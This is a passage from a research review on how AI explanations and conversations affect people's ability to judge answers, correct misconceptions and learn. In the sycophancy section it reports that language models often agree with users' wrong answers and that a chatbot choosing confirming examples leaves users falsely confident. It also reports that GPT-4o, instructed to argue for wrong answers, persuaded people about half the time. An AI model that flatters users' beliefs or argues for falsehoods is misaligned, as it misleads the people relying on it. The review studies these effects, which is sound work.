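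People may accept more answers because they can judge them better or just because they have become less demanding. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each answer strikes people as more or less convincing and that they accept those above some threshold. The measure d′ is the number of standard deviations by which right answers seem more convincing, on average, than wrong ones:

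d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. In the example, it is 0.93 without explanations and 0.90 with them. People are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with explanations, and the change in how often they accept answers comes almost entirely from a lower threshold for accepting them.

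### Used cars and persuasive stories

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar with real people. They asked 240 adults, none of them car dealers or appraisers, to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants saw a verdict on each car from GPT-5.1, a language model, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also read an explanation, and some saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

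| What participants saw | Right verdicts accepted (%) | Wrong verdicts accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68 | 56 | 61.8 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72 | 64 | 63.1 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72 | 60 | 63.9 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77 | 65 | 66.9 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by five points while people catch fewer errors. By the formula above, d′ rises from 0.31 to 0.38, so most of the gain came from people being more willing to accept the verdicts. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than any group did. The benefit of explanations was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and the overall benefit of the separate verdicts was not significant.

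Showing participants the separate verdicts had an effect only when the verdicts agreed. Participants who could see the agreement accepted 80% of the right verdicts, compared with 71% among those who couldn't, but they caught 25% of the errors, compared with 37.5%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts also came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Showing disagreement made no difference, perhaps because nobody had explained what it meant.

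Explanations written to persuade have not done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from a few facts whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older model, and three quarters also read an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. None of the explanations reliably changed accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, but reliance fell back with the most persuasive explanations, which seem to have been too forceful. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance came on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

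This pattern is older than language models. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

### Trained tutors and novices

People who know a subject should be harder to mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. All of them studied guidelines on how to praise students, such as praising effort rather than talent, and then judged whether particular remarks followed the guidelines. For each remark, they saw a label from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4 also gave a written reason.

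| Group | Support | Mistakes where the AI was wrong (%) | Mistakes where the AI was right (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | None | 51.6 | 25.1 | 69.6 |
| Tutors | Label | 66.0 | 20.6 | 70.3 |
| Tutors | Label and reason | 75.0 | 15.6 | 72.6 |
| Novices | None | 53.6 | 22.3 | 71.4 |
| Novices | Label | 75.5 | 13.4 | 74.2 |
| Novices | Label and reason | 79.7 | 11.5 | 74.8 |

Novices followed wrong labels more often than tutors did, while tutors rejected right labels more often. Since most labels were right, novices were slightly more accurate overall. Written reasons made both groups accept more labels, both right and wrong, and had no reliable effect on accuracy. Tutors also took longer when reasons were included, spending about 10 seconds on each remark instead of 6.

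GPT-4's labels did not cause every mistake that people shared with it. The rows without AI help show that both groups misjudged about half of the remarks GPT-4 mislabelled even when they saw no label, presumably because these were difficult cases. The tutors' error rate with wrong labels was 66%, only about 14 points higher than when they worked alone.

Those rows also cast doubt on the comparison between experts and novices. The tutors were no better than the novices at the task itself, so the difference in how they treated the AI probably reflects confidence more than knowledge. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Confidence does seem to matter by itself, though keeping their own answer helps confident people only if they tend to be right. In a visual-puzzle experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen,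 Feng and colleagues, 2026), people answered alone and then saw a different answer from an AI. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident.

### Problems people know, might solve or can't solve

Researchers can also study knowledge by asking people about each problem separately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The graduates had studied these subjects, but most could not solve problems this hard. The researchers showed each person four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

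Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they did not record how the first model had reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ |
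|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and it did as well as the arguments for and against by d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart. The d′ values are calculated from the printed percentages, and the differences between the kinds of explanation are too small to rank them with any confidence.

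People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when acting on a wrong answer would be harmful. They accepted about seven fewer of every hundred wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but Palod and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. The ranking would also change with a more accurate AI. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those who read the full reasoning would have judged 72% of its answers correctly, compared with 66% for those who read the arguments for and against.

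Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The next table shows how accurately they then judged the AI's answers. Palod and colleagues don't report how many judgments each figure rests on, so the counts in brackets are whole numbers that reproduce their percentages and totals.

| Accuracy (%) | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
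|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 (35) | 47.4 (97) | 46.7 (60) |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 (13) | 61.0 (105) | 51.2 (82) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 (13) | 64.0 (89) | 56.7 (90) |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2 (24) | 51.8 (83) | 57.0 (93) |
| Full reasoning | 63.6 (11) | 61.7 (94) | 58.9 (95) |

People who knew the solution did well when shown only the answer. Explanations may have distracted them, which would resemble the expertise reversal effect. But three of the five figures in that column rest on 13 judgments or fewer, and a single person could have supplied more than half of them.

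People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly worse than a coin flip when they saw only the answer, and about 5 to 12 points better than that with each kind of explanation. There were few judgments, and each person made eight of them, so even the largest of these gains could be chance. The clearest difference is in the middle column, where the two-sided arguments raised accuracy by almost 17 points.

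Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Among people who might have solved the problem, false trust was 51% when they saw only the answer and 36% when they saw arguments for and against it. Among people who couldn't have solved it, the figures were 54% and 46%, but false trust was lowest, at 44%, for those who read the full reasoning.

How helpful participants found an explanation was a poor guide to how well they judged the answer. The argument for the answer got the best ratings, and participants found it helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, whereas they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly when they found it unhelpful. Confusing reasoning may have been a sign that the model had made a mistake. But participants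 chose their own ratings, so the comparison can't show that confusion made them better judges.

### What an argument against the answer adds

A one-sided argument encourages readers to assume the answer is true and see how well it fits. Koehler gave the same account of why people become more confident in a possibility after explaining it. A counterargument may interrupt this process. In the firefighter experiments, a second, opposing explanation could undo the effect of the first, although participants wrote both explanations themselves. Debate is a related method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

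The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. In medicine, for instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper also points out that a layperson may be convinced by technical terms in an explanation that a doctor would recognize as flawed. This is a problem for the proposal when no doctor is involved, because the person weighing the arguments has to know which ones are good.

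In one example from the exam study, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral, the area under a curve. The argument against its answer was a list of mistakes that somebody might make in this kind of calculation, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result. The AI had made none of these mistakes. A reader who can't follow the calculation can't tell from the list whether it contains an error, only that errors are possible, as they are in any calculation. Such counterarguments may make people more cautious without making them better at spotting mistakes.

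### Law school questions and visual puzzles

The most encouraging recent result comes from Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 university students, in four groups of 20, ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers to the questions, which the researchers had chosen so that six answers were right and four wrong. A wrong answer from ChatGPT-5 counted as corrected only if the student chose the right option instead.

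| What students saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. A greater tendency to accept answers can't alone explain this, because it would have lowered the number of corrections. These students were also the only group to score above the AI's own 60%.

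One possible reason is that the explanations covered every option, not only the chosen answer. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each option and how it related to the argument, and they did not edit the results. A student who found the comment on a rejected option more sensible than the one on the chosen option had a reason to switch. The explanations may therefore have worked partly as arguments for and against each option, but the researchers didn't test explanations that defended only the chosen answer.

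The result needs to be replicated. All the corrections concern the same four questions, so one or two unusual questions could account for much of the difference. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The difference in accuracy is large enough that such an error probably doesn't matter there, but the evidence on corrections is less certain. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

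The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which eight panels of shapes follow hidden rules and the solver chooses the missing ninth. In a first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation in words or a map of the regions that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after the AI's answer and 49% after the explanation. Only their confidence rose after the explanation, from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

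A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups. Those without AI help solved 25% of the puzzles, and those with it solved between 54% and 61%. Adding a written explanation, a map or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no reliable difference. Students who read explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but the differences among the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction.

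Cohen and colleagues suggest that words explain a verbal argument better than a pattern of shapes, because someone solving a shape puzzle has to translate each sentence back into a picture. But the experiments also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle explanations, sometimes miscounted the shapes, and the researchers had to add the correct numbers to its prompts. Better explanations of the puzzles might have helped.

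### Can the explanation be checked?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Most tasks, it argues, don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between explanations that seem sensible to people, those that reflect how the model really worked, and those that help people achieve their goals. An explanation could meet the first two criteria without meeting the third. For example, it might describe clearly and truthfully how an AI judged the price of a car, but the buyer would still not know whether the price was fair. Mishra and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for their results, because their explanations described how the AI had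 reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

The proposal fits the LSAT result, because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them. For example, a question might include the argument "All the ripe apples in this shop are red, and this apple is red, so it must be ripe." An explanation might point out that unripe apples could be red too. A reader who had missed this can confirm it by rereading the argument, without knowing anything about apples. By contrast, nobody can confirm from a student's age, study time and absences whether the student passed. The explanations in the student experiment drew on facts that participants could already see, and accuracy didn't improve.

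Explanations raised accuracy slightly for the used cars, although they gave buyers no way to verify a price. If any rise in accuracy counts as help, this is an exception to Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. But Fok and Weld were mainly concerned with whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and no group of car buyers did better than the AI.

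With the visual puzzles, solvers could in principle check a stated rule against the panels, and the tutors and novices could compare each remark with guidelines they had just studied. Explanations did not help in either case. These results don't refute the proposal that explanations help only if people can verify them, because people who can check an explanation may still not do so, or may check it incorrectly.

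However, the proposal would be hard to refute if researchers decided only after the experiment which explanations had let people check the answer. A proper test would keep the explanation the same and give only some people the means to check the answer, which none of these experiments did.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) came closer than most studies to directly observing people check an AI's answers. It gave non-experts an AI's verdicts on whether claims were true and let them open the evidence behind each verdict. Participants used the evidence regardless of the kind of explanation they saw, the AI's level of certainty, or whether its verdict was right. They used it less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

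This is a sensible way to save effort, provided that bad explanations look bad. But when a wrong verdict comes with a convincing explanation, readers have little reason to open the evidence. Participants also tried to judge how reliable the sources were, although Warren had deliberately left out the sources' names. They apparently recognised that evidence is only as reliable as its source, but non-experts may be unable to judge a source even when it is named.

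### The knowledge that checking requires

Checking an answer often takes much less knowledge than finding it. For example, calculating the integral in the exam study requires spotting a symmetry and integrating by parts twice, but a student can check the AI's answer by knowing that an integral is an area and working out a few values of the curve. The curve never rises above 0.6, and the region under it is about 3.1 units wide, so the area must be less than 1.9. This rules out the other three options, which were all greater than 4, and leaves the AI's answer of about 0.47. An explanation that pointed this out would have let many students verify the answer without following the calculation.

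None of the printed explanations of that problem did so. They repeated the steps of the calculation, which readers can check only if they know how to carry them out. This may be why people who might have solved a problem seemed to gain more from the arguments than people who couldn't. They knew enough to follow steps they couldn't find themselves.

In some subjects, even checking an AI's answer takes expertise. The clinicians needed it when they went back to a recording to test an AI's estimate of an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. Among the car buyers, those who knew more about cars overrode the AI's wrong answers more often, although everyone could see each car's photographs and specifications.

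People who check an answer carefully can also misjudge it if they check it against a false belief. The girl who believed that the heart cleans the blood would have judged a correct explanation of the lungs to be wrong, and would have accepted one that said the heart does the cleaning.

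## Can an explanation correct a belief that is already wrong?

The girl who thought the heart cleans the blood might also read a correct explanation of the lungs without noticing that it contradicts her belief. Teachers have long tried to correct such misconceptions with specially written texts, and researchers now use conversations with AI systems too. Nearly all the evidence is about explanations people receive, though in some of the AI conversations people also had to state their own reasons.

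### Naming the misconception first

In a refutation text, the writer states a common misconception, says it is wrong, and explains the correct account. A refutation text for the girl might begin: "Many people think the heart cleans the blood. It doesn't. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, which remove carbon dioxide and add oxygen." An ordinary expository text would contain only the last sentence. A pupil could learn from it that the lungs add oxygen and still believe that the heart does too, because she never thinks of the two ideas together.

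According to a leading theory, an old idea stays in memory after a person learns a new one, and the two compete to come to mind. A refutation text makes the reader think of both at once, which researchers call co-activation. The reader can then notice that the ideas conflict, and the correct one, which the text explains, is more likely to come to mind in future.

Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), tested how much difference the refutation makes. They had 95 undergraduates judge six common misconceptions about science and then read a text on each. Three were refutation texts, which included a statement rejecting the misconception, and three were expository texts, which were almost identical but left that statement out.

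| Misconceptions believed (%) | Before reading | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61 | 21 | 29 |
| Expository text | 66 | 40 | 45 |

The correct explanation alone produced much of the improvement, but adding the refutation helped, and most of the benefit lasted for two weeks. The experiment may understate the benefit of the refutation, because everyone had just judged the misconceptions true or false, so readers of the expository texts may have had them in mind too.

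Students who found a text more surprising were more likely to give up the misconception, and surprise statistically accounted for part of the advantage of refutation texts. Surprised readers may have noticed that the text conflicted with what they believed. But students rated their surprise after reading, so they may have been surprised because the text had already convinced them.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), the latest meta-analysis, covers 76 studies with 10,265 participants. People who read refutation texts ended with beliefs 0.37 standard deviations more accurate than those of people who read other texts, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The benefit did not vary detectably with the time between reading and testing. However, Mason and Geller cite several individual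 studies in which misconceptions returned to their original level.

The advantage of refutation texts varied between studies. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.53 and 1.26. If effects follow a bell curve, this range implies that a refutation text would do worse than an ordinary one in about a fifth of studies. Danielson and colleagues still describe the advantage as consistent, because none of the 26 features they examined, such as subject and type of test, explained the variation. They found no widespread backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the misconception.

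Researchers also disagree about how well corrections of scientific misinformation work in general. An earlier meta-analysis found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that finding in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

Two other results suggest that people's reasons for a belief matter. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons for the false claim. This fits the firefighter experiments, in which people held a belief more firmly after explaining it. Telling people only that a claim is false also leaves them without an explanation for whatever the old belief explained. In an experiment reported by Swire in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, more detailed explanations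 of why a claim was true or false led to more lasting changes in belief.

### Explaining how global warming works

Unlike the workings of the heart, global warming is a political issue for many Americans. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Ranney and Clark first asked 270 park visitors and college students in San Diego how global warming works. Nobody described the central process correctly, and 74% wrongly named damage to the ozone layer as a major cause.

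Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation of global warming. Sunlight reaches the Earth mostly as visible light, and the Earth sends the energy back out as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy leaves slowly. When people add more of these gases, the energy leaves even more slowly, and the Earth warms.

In one experiment, 38 Americans read this explanation online. Their average score for understanding the process rose from 1.9 to 4.8 out of 9. Those who took another test about five days later averaged 3.9. Participants' acceptance that global warming is happening and that people cause it rose much less, from 6.3 to 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 9, but the gain lasted. The change in acceptance was not reliably related to how conservative participants were (a correlation of −0.03). Of the eight most conservative participants, five became more accepting and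 one slightly less.

This is weak evidence that the explanation works equally well across the political spectrum. With 38 people, the true correlation could easily be from about −0.35 to 0.29. The experiment also had no comparison group that read something else. The average participant already leaned towards accepting global warming, so for many the text filled a gap in their knowledge rather than correcting a false belief. Even then, people understood the process far better afterwards but were only slightly more convinced that global warming was happening.

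Later studies reached different results on whether explaining the process of global warming changes beliefs more than describing its consequences. Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020), in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, found that it did, especially among conservatives. But Taube, Ranney and colleagues, in *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, found in four studies with 845 people that explaining the process did not always increase acceptance. When it did, it worked no better than describing the consequences.

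### Talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory

Unlike a writer, who has to guess what readers believe, a chatbot can ask them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory told GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, about the theory and the evidence they thought supported it. The model replied with counterarguments to that evidence, and the conversation continued for several rounds.

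On average, the conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs and, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), among people who strongly distrusted AI. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. Costello and colleagues have since posted a correction archive for the study's data, where they still give the figure of 20%.

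This is a large effect for a short conversation, but it leaves most of the belief in place. A 20% reduction would take someone from 80% sure of a theory to 64% sure, so they would still think it was probably true.

The conversations gave people facts, answers to their own reasons, and the attention of a patient listener, any of which might have changed their minds. *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, attributes the effect to the factual evidence. Other findings are consistent with this. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that found that fact-checking and alternative explanations can modestly reduce conspiracy beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including members of the original team, reports that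 conversations with AI also reduce belief in theories with centuries of prejudice behind them.

Facts could be harder to dismiss when they address people's own reasons for a belief. People can explain away a single fact that doesn't fit their theory, as they did with anomalies in earlier experiments, but they may find it harder to keep the theory after each reason they gave for it has been rebutted.

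According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. The study therefore shows what happens when a persuasive chatbot argues for an accurate view, but not whether it could persuade people of a false one just as easily.

### When the adviser argues for the wrong answer

The best evidence on this question comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The claims were specific, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks.

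In 448 sessions, people gave a first answer about a claim and then discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, and that side was correct about half the time. The next table shows how often people switched answers when the model argued against their first answer.

| Situation | All (%) | Mainstream (%) | Sceptical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, adviser right | 75 | 78 | 72 |
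| Person right, adviser wrong | 51 | 61 | 39 |

The adviser was more persuasive when it was right, but when it was wrong, people still gave up correct answers about half the time. Persuasion doesn't explain all of these changes, since some people changed their answers even when the adviser agreed with them. This happened in 19% of sessions in which both were wrong and 10% of those in which both were right.

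The kind of argument the adviser used would not have helped people much to tell when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the adviser's methods of persuasion. The most common method was presenting conflicting evidence, whether the adviser was right or wrong. The models found it in 52% to 56% of cases when the adviser was right and 43% to 48% when it was wrong, depending on the group of judges.

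These were single judgments about specific claims, which people may give up more easily than a conspiracy theory they have believed for years. The 75% and the conspiracy study's 20% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of conversation is more persuasive.

### Two advisers on opposite sides

In another 448 sessions, people heard two copies of GPT-4o debate the claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. After each pair of arguments, people could question either side.

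| Accuracy before and after (%) | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debates raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points both among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for people with mainstream beliefs, 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, because they compared accuracy after a debate with accuracy after hearing one adviser. A single adviser made people with mainstream beliefs less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could also be due to chance.

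The two groups began with similar accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. When the adviser was wrong, people with mainstream beliefs gave up correct answers more often than sceptics did.

Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, though not a good one. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who always claimed a 50% chance of being right would score 0.25. People did slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after hearing one adviser (0.335).

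Whether a debate is better than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. From the study's counts, people were right 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more often, they would do better with the adviser alone than with debate (70% accuracy) once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when an adviser is unreliable or has a reason to mislead, but people without expertise may not know when that is the case.

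### Answers chosen to agree with the user

A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief by agreeing with it. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs at the expense of truth. Training may encourage it, because developers train models on people's ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research in which telling models a wrong answer led them to agree with it an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families. It also cites a study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated the AI's replies as better.

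Batista and Griffiths adapted a 1960 puzzle to find out how this happens. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round, GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, and the researchers varied its instructions. In every instructed version described below, it gave only sequences that fitted the true rule.

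| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule (%) | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9 | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often but became far less confident. In that group, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison somewhat. Contradicting guesses rather than confirming them clearly affected confidence, but its advantage in finding the rule could be due to chance.

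In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions on choosing sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot. So the problem seems to be which examples people see, not necessarily flattery.

### Why agreeable evidence misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that sycophancy can mislead even someone without the common tendency to look for evidence that supports what they think. Suppose the true rule allows 100 sequences, and a narrower, false rule allows only 10 of them. A user gives the narrow rule an 80% chance of being correct and the broad one a 20% chance.

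If the chatbot picks sequences at random from those the true rule allows, each of the 10 has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. Seeing one of them should therefore multiply the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 10, from 4:1 to 40:1, a probability of about 98%. Seeing three in a row would raise the odds to 4,000:1.

This reasoning is correct only if the chatbot picks at random. A chatbot that picks sequences to fit the user's guess will show one of those 10 whichever rule is true, so the sequence is not evidence for either rule. The user calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the examples are a random sample.

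Now imagine 100 users with these same beliefs, who state their guesses in proportion to them, so that 80 propose the narrow rule and 20 the broad one. The sycophantic chatbot shows all 80 a sequence that fits the narrow rule. It shows the other 20 a random sequence that fits the broad rule, and 2 of these will happen to fit the narrow rule as well. The result is that 82 users become about 98% sure of the false rule and 18 learn that it is wrong. Averaged over all 100, confidence in the false rule is 0.82 × 97.6%, or 80%, exactly what it was before. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

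average belief after a sycophantic example = average belief before it

The users have made no progress as a group, but most are now more certain. With random examples, 90 of the 100 would see a sequence that rules out the narrow rule, and average confidence in that rule would fall to about 10%.

The result depends on users guessing in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 instead proposed the rule they thought most likely, all would become 98% sure of the false rule, and the group would end up further from the truth than it started.

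Batista and Griffiths accept that deeply held beliefs may respond differently from beliefs about a low-stakes number puzzle, but a similar problem occurs with global warming. In another of Ranney and Clark's experiments, students at the University of California, Berkeley, saw true but misleading statistics of the kind campaigners use to cast doubt on climate change. One well-known example is that the Earth cooled slightly between 1940 and 1975, although it has warmed over the past 130 years. After two such statistics, students' average acceptance of global warming fell from 6.5 to 6.2 out of 9, and among students who saw eight it was 5.9. In a separate experiment, seven representative statistics raised acceptance from 6.4 to 6.8.

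The misleading statistics moved people about as far from the scientific consensus as the representative ones moved people towards it. The two experiments used different people and different numbers of statistics, so they can't show which kind of statistic is more persuasive. None of the misleading statistics was false, so checking each one separately would not have revealed that they were misleading.

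## Do people learn more when a machine's explanation is fitted to what they believe?

The sycophantic chatbot in the number puzzle fitted its examples to each person's guess, and people learned little from them. Good human tutors also consider what a student thinks, but they use it to decide what to explain. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can help people learn by doing the same. Most of their evidence concerns explanations people receive, although some systems leave part of the reasoning to the learner.

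### Doing better with AI and learning from it

In most experiments on AI advice, researchers counted how often people were right while they could see the AI's answer. To measure learning, researchers have to test people afterward without the AI.

In a study of nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that AI can improve students' practice grades but worsen their later performance without it. Students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of solutions got grades 127% higher. Once the AI was removed, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had it. Students who had used the version with hints largely avoided this loss.

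Such a loss isn't typical. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared 13 randomised experiments that tested students without AI after they had studied with it, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the student, and gains where it acted as a coach. For example, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that access to an AI tutor based on the course text improved exam results by 0.34 standard deviations in a study of 334 university students.

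In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The roughly half who could use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on an immediate test, which everyone took without AI, and kept most of their lead a week later. Up to a third of the initial gain may have come from cheating, which was more common among students who had been allowed AI.

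How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who had it do the work for them wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than students without AI did, but had no advantage (0.02) when they wrote alone a week later. Those who worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, did only slightly better than students without AI at first (0.05) and somewhat better a week later (0.22), though the later difference could be due to chance. Students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

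### Leaving the conclusion to the learner

An earlier study, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), varied how much of the reasoning the AI left to people. It asked them which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second sometimes came with help from the AI, and the third tested what they had learned. The AI was simulated and always right, although participants read that it was only right most of the time.

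Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the normalised gain from the first question about each fact to the third, and immediate benefit as the normalised gain from the first to the second. If a person's share of right answers fell, the researchers divided the fall by the largest possible fall, so someone who went from 50% to 25% would score −0.5. The last column of the table shows learning when the same people had no help and found out only whether their answer was right.

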